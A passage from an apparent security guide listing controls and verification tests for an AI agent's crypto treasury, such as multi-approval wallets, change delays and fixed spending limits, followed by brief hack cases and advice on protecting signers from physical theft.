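|---|---|---|
| 1 | A treasury that the agent can't instruct and that needs at least two approvals | Read the rule on the blockchain or in the custodian's records; have one signer try a small transfer alone, which fails |
| 2 | Signing on separate devices, after reading the amount and address there | Send signers an unannounced proposal to the wrong company-owned address; they refuse it |
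| 3 | A 48-hour wait before any change to limits, signers or recipients | Request a higher limit; everyone gets the message and one person cancels the change |
| 4 | A daily limit on the agent's wallet that the hosting dashboard can't change | Use a dashboard login to try to raise it; the attempt fails |
| 5 | A registrar without manual recovery, and a registry lock | Look up the domain's public record; the "server" status codes appear |
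| 6 | Written answers on support overrides from email, hosting and wallet companies | Change a harmless contact detail; both notification addresses get a notice |
| 7 | Short-lived credentials that the system cancels by itself after an alert | Trigger the alert with a test credential; it stops working before anyone responds |

Hacken's cases show why the tests in the first two rows matter. The stablecoin company StablR had three keys but still lost $2.8 million, because any one of them was enough to create new tokens. A project called SUPERFORTUNE lost $5.66 million after somebody tampered with the destination address of a transfer from its multisignature wallet.

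Signers also need protection from physical attack. Chainalysis estimated that violent robberies and kidnappings of crypto holders took $30 million in the first half of 2026, or $107 million including blocked and attempted thefts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). The firm should keep signers' names off its website and social media, and search for them every few months. It should also tell signers that nobody expects them to resist.
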